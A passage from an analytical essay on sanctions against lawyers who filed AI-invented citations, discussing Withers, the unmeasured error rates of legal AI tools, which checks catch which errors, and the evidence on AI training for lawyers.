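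Withers's lead lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, worked alone and had no AI policy. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. The court fined her $2,500 and the city's lead lawyer $3,500, and barred both from appearing before it for two years. The local lawyers had not used AI or known that their colleagues had. One had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read himself. The court fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case.

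Wilson apologised at a hearing in January 2026. In March she filed documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited non-existent statutes and more non-existent cases. The Mississippi court had not yet fined her, so her conduct shows that a public hearing and the threat of a penalty weren't enough to make her check her citations, but it doesn't show whether a fine would have been.

Still, *Withers* can't show how well policies or hearings usually work, because lawyers who follow their firm's policy, or who start checking after an embarrassing hearing, wouldn't normally appear in a later sanctions order.

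### Calibrated checking without error rates

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, sees *Withers* as a sign of a deeper problem. The firm's policy told lawyers to verify, but not how much verification this tool and this task required. His argument, published in July 2026, runs as follows:

1. The rules ask lawyers to match their checking to the tool and the task.
2. To do that, a lawyer needs to know how often, how badly and how noticeably the tool fails at the task.
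3. For most legal work, nobody has measured this. A New York State Bar Association committee acknowledged that independent benchmarks were unavailable, then told lawyers to vet their tools anyway.
4. Institutions therefore require procedures instead, such as policies, training, sign-offs and small trials. These can show that people followed the steps, but not that the steps catch errors.

New York guidance tells legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates, but this is hard to do with a small trial. Suppose a lawyer tries a tool on 20 documents and finds no errors. A tool that gets 14% of documents wrong would still pass that test about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰), so she can't be sure her tool's error rate is lower than that. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 documents without an error, and the developer might update the model before she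 finished.

Williams identifies software that finds relevant documents for a lawsuit as one area of legal work with good evidence. The set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample by hand, and researchers can calculate the share of relevant documents the software found. Courts have accepted such measurements for more than a decade. A newly written brief is harder to assess because there may be no agreed correct version to compare it with.

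The best reply to Williams is that lawyers can look up cases without knowing the tool's error rate. A lawyer who searches for every citation will catch nearly all invented cases, whether the tool invents 1% or 30% of its citations. Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate tools. That makes *Withers* a weak example for his argument, because the city's lawyer checked nothing, rather than misjudging how much to check, and looking up the four cases would have exposed the problem.

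### Where looking up cases stops working

The same search would have found nothing wrong in *Fletcher*, because none of the 21 errors Elrod lists is an invented case. The table sorts the errors by the check needed to find them.

| Check | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|
| Look up the case | 0 |
| Search the opinion for the quoted words | 15 |
| Search the opponent's brief for the quoted words | 1 |
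| Read the opinion and compare it with the claim | 4 |
| Check the facts in the case file | 1 |

Searching for a quotation is still simple and doesn't require knowing an error rate, so the reply can cover those 16 errors if the duty extends to quotations. Under some rules, it may not. *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (Myers, 2026), an Ontario case from March 2026, describes a lawyer who cited real cases with correct references but added quotations that did not appear in them. The lawyer, who denied using AI, could truthfully have certified that the cases were authentic.

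Misread holdings take more work to catch. The *Fletcher* brief cited one decision as reversing a penalty when the court had upheld it, which anyone who read the decision would have noticed. Subtler misreadings require close attention to long opinions, and a lawyer with 40 citations has to decide which opinions to read most closely. Knowing whether her tool misreads 1% of cases or 20%, and on which subjects, would help her decide. She wouldn't need to know this if she read every opinion carefully, as lawyers arguably should anyway, so the reply is weaker here but still partly holds.

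It does fail for omissions. New York's model rule and Florida's rule cover what is in a document, and neither requires the signer to certify that no important case is missing. How much research a lawyer should repeat to find missing cases depends on how often the tool omits them. Suppose repeating the research costs $1,500 of her time and would reliably find a controlling case, and missing that case would cost the client $20,000. Repeating it is worthwhile if the tool misses a controlling case more than 7.5% of the time. Without a measured rate, she can't tell whether her tool exceeds that threshold, which is the difficulty Williams describes.

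### What is known about training

Williams notes that training is popular with institutions because it is cheap and shows that they are doing something. New York's court system requires AI training for its entire workforce. Judges also order it as a sanction. In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to take a course on generative AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). She also had to create "clear procedures" at her firm. In *Withers*, the court ordered Wilson to take a course too. Both had to submit proof that they attended, but attendance doesn't show that they now check their citations.

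The *Withers* court gave this order only to Wilson because the city's lead lawyer had already had such training. She said that most of the courses she attended in 2025 covered AI. So one of the two lawyers who filed material that AI had made up had taken courses on the subject, and the other had not. This shows that a course doesn't guarantee checking, but two lawyers are too few to show whether courses make checking more common.

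The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan is better evidence that training can change behaviour. Judges who took the targeted course seemed to shift towards safer tasks, but the trial didn't record whether they verified the answers.

The content of a course probably matters. The city's lawyer already had a policy that required her to verify the software's output, so she would have learned little from another lecture on hallucinations. Practice might help more. Instructors could give lawyers a memorandum with planted errors, show them which ones they missed, and test them again some months later with a new memorandum. A survey that Williams cites found that most people in law firms had received no training in generative AI, so a bar association could still train a randomly chosen half of its volunteers and compare how many errors each half catches before training the rest.
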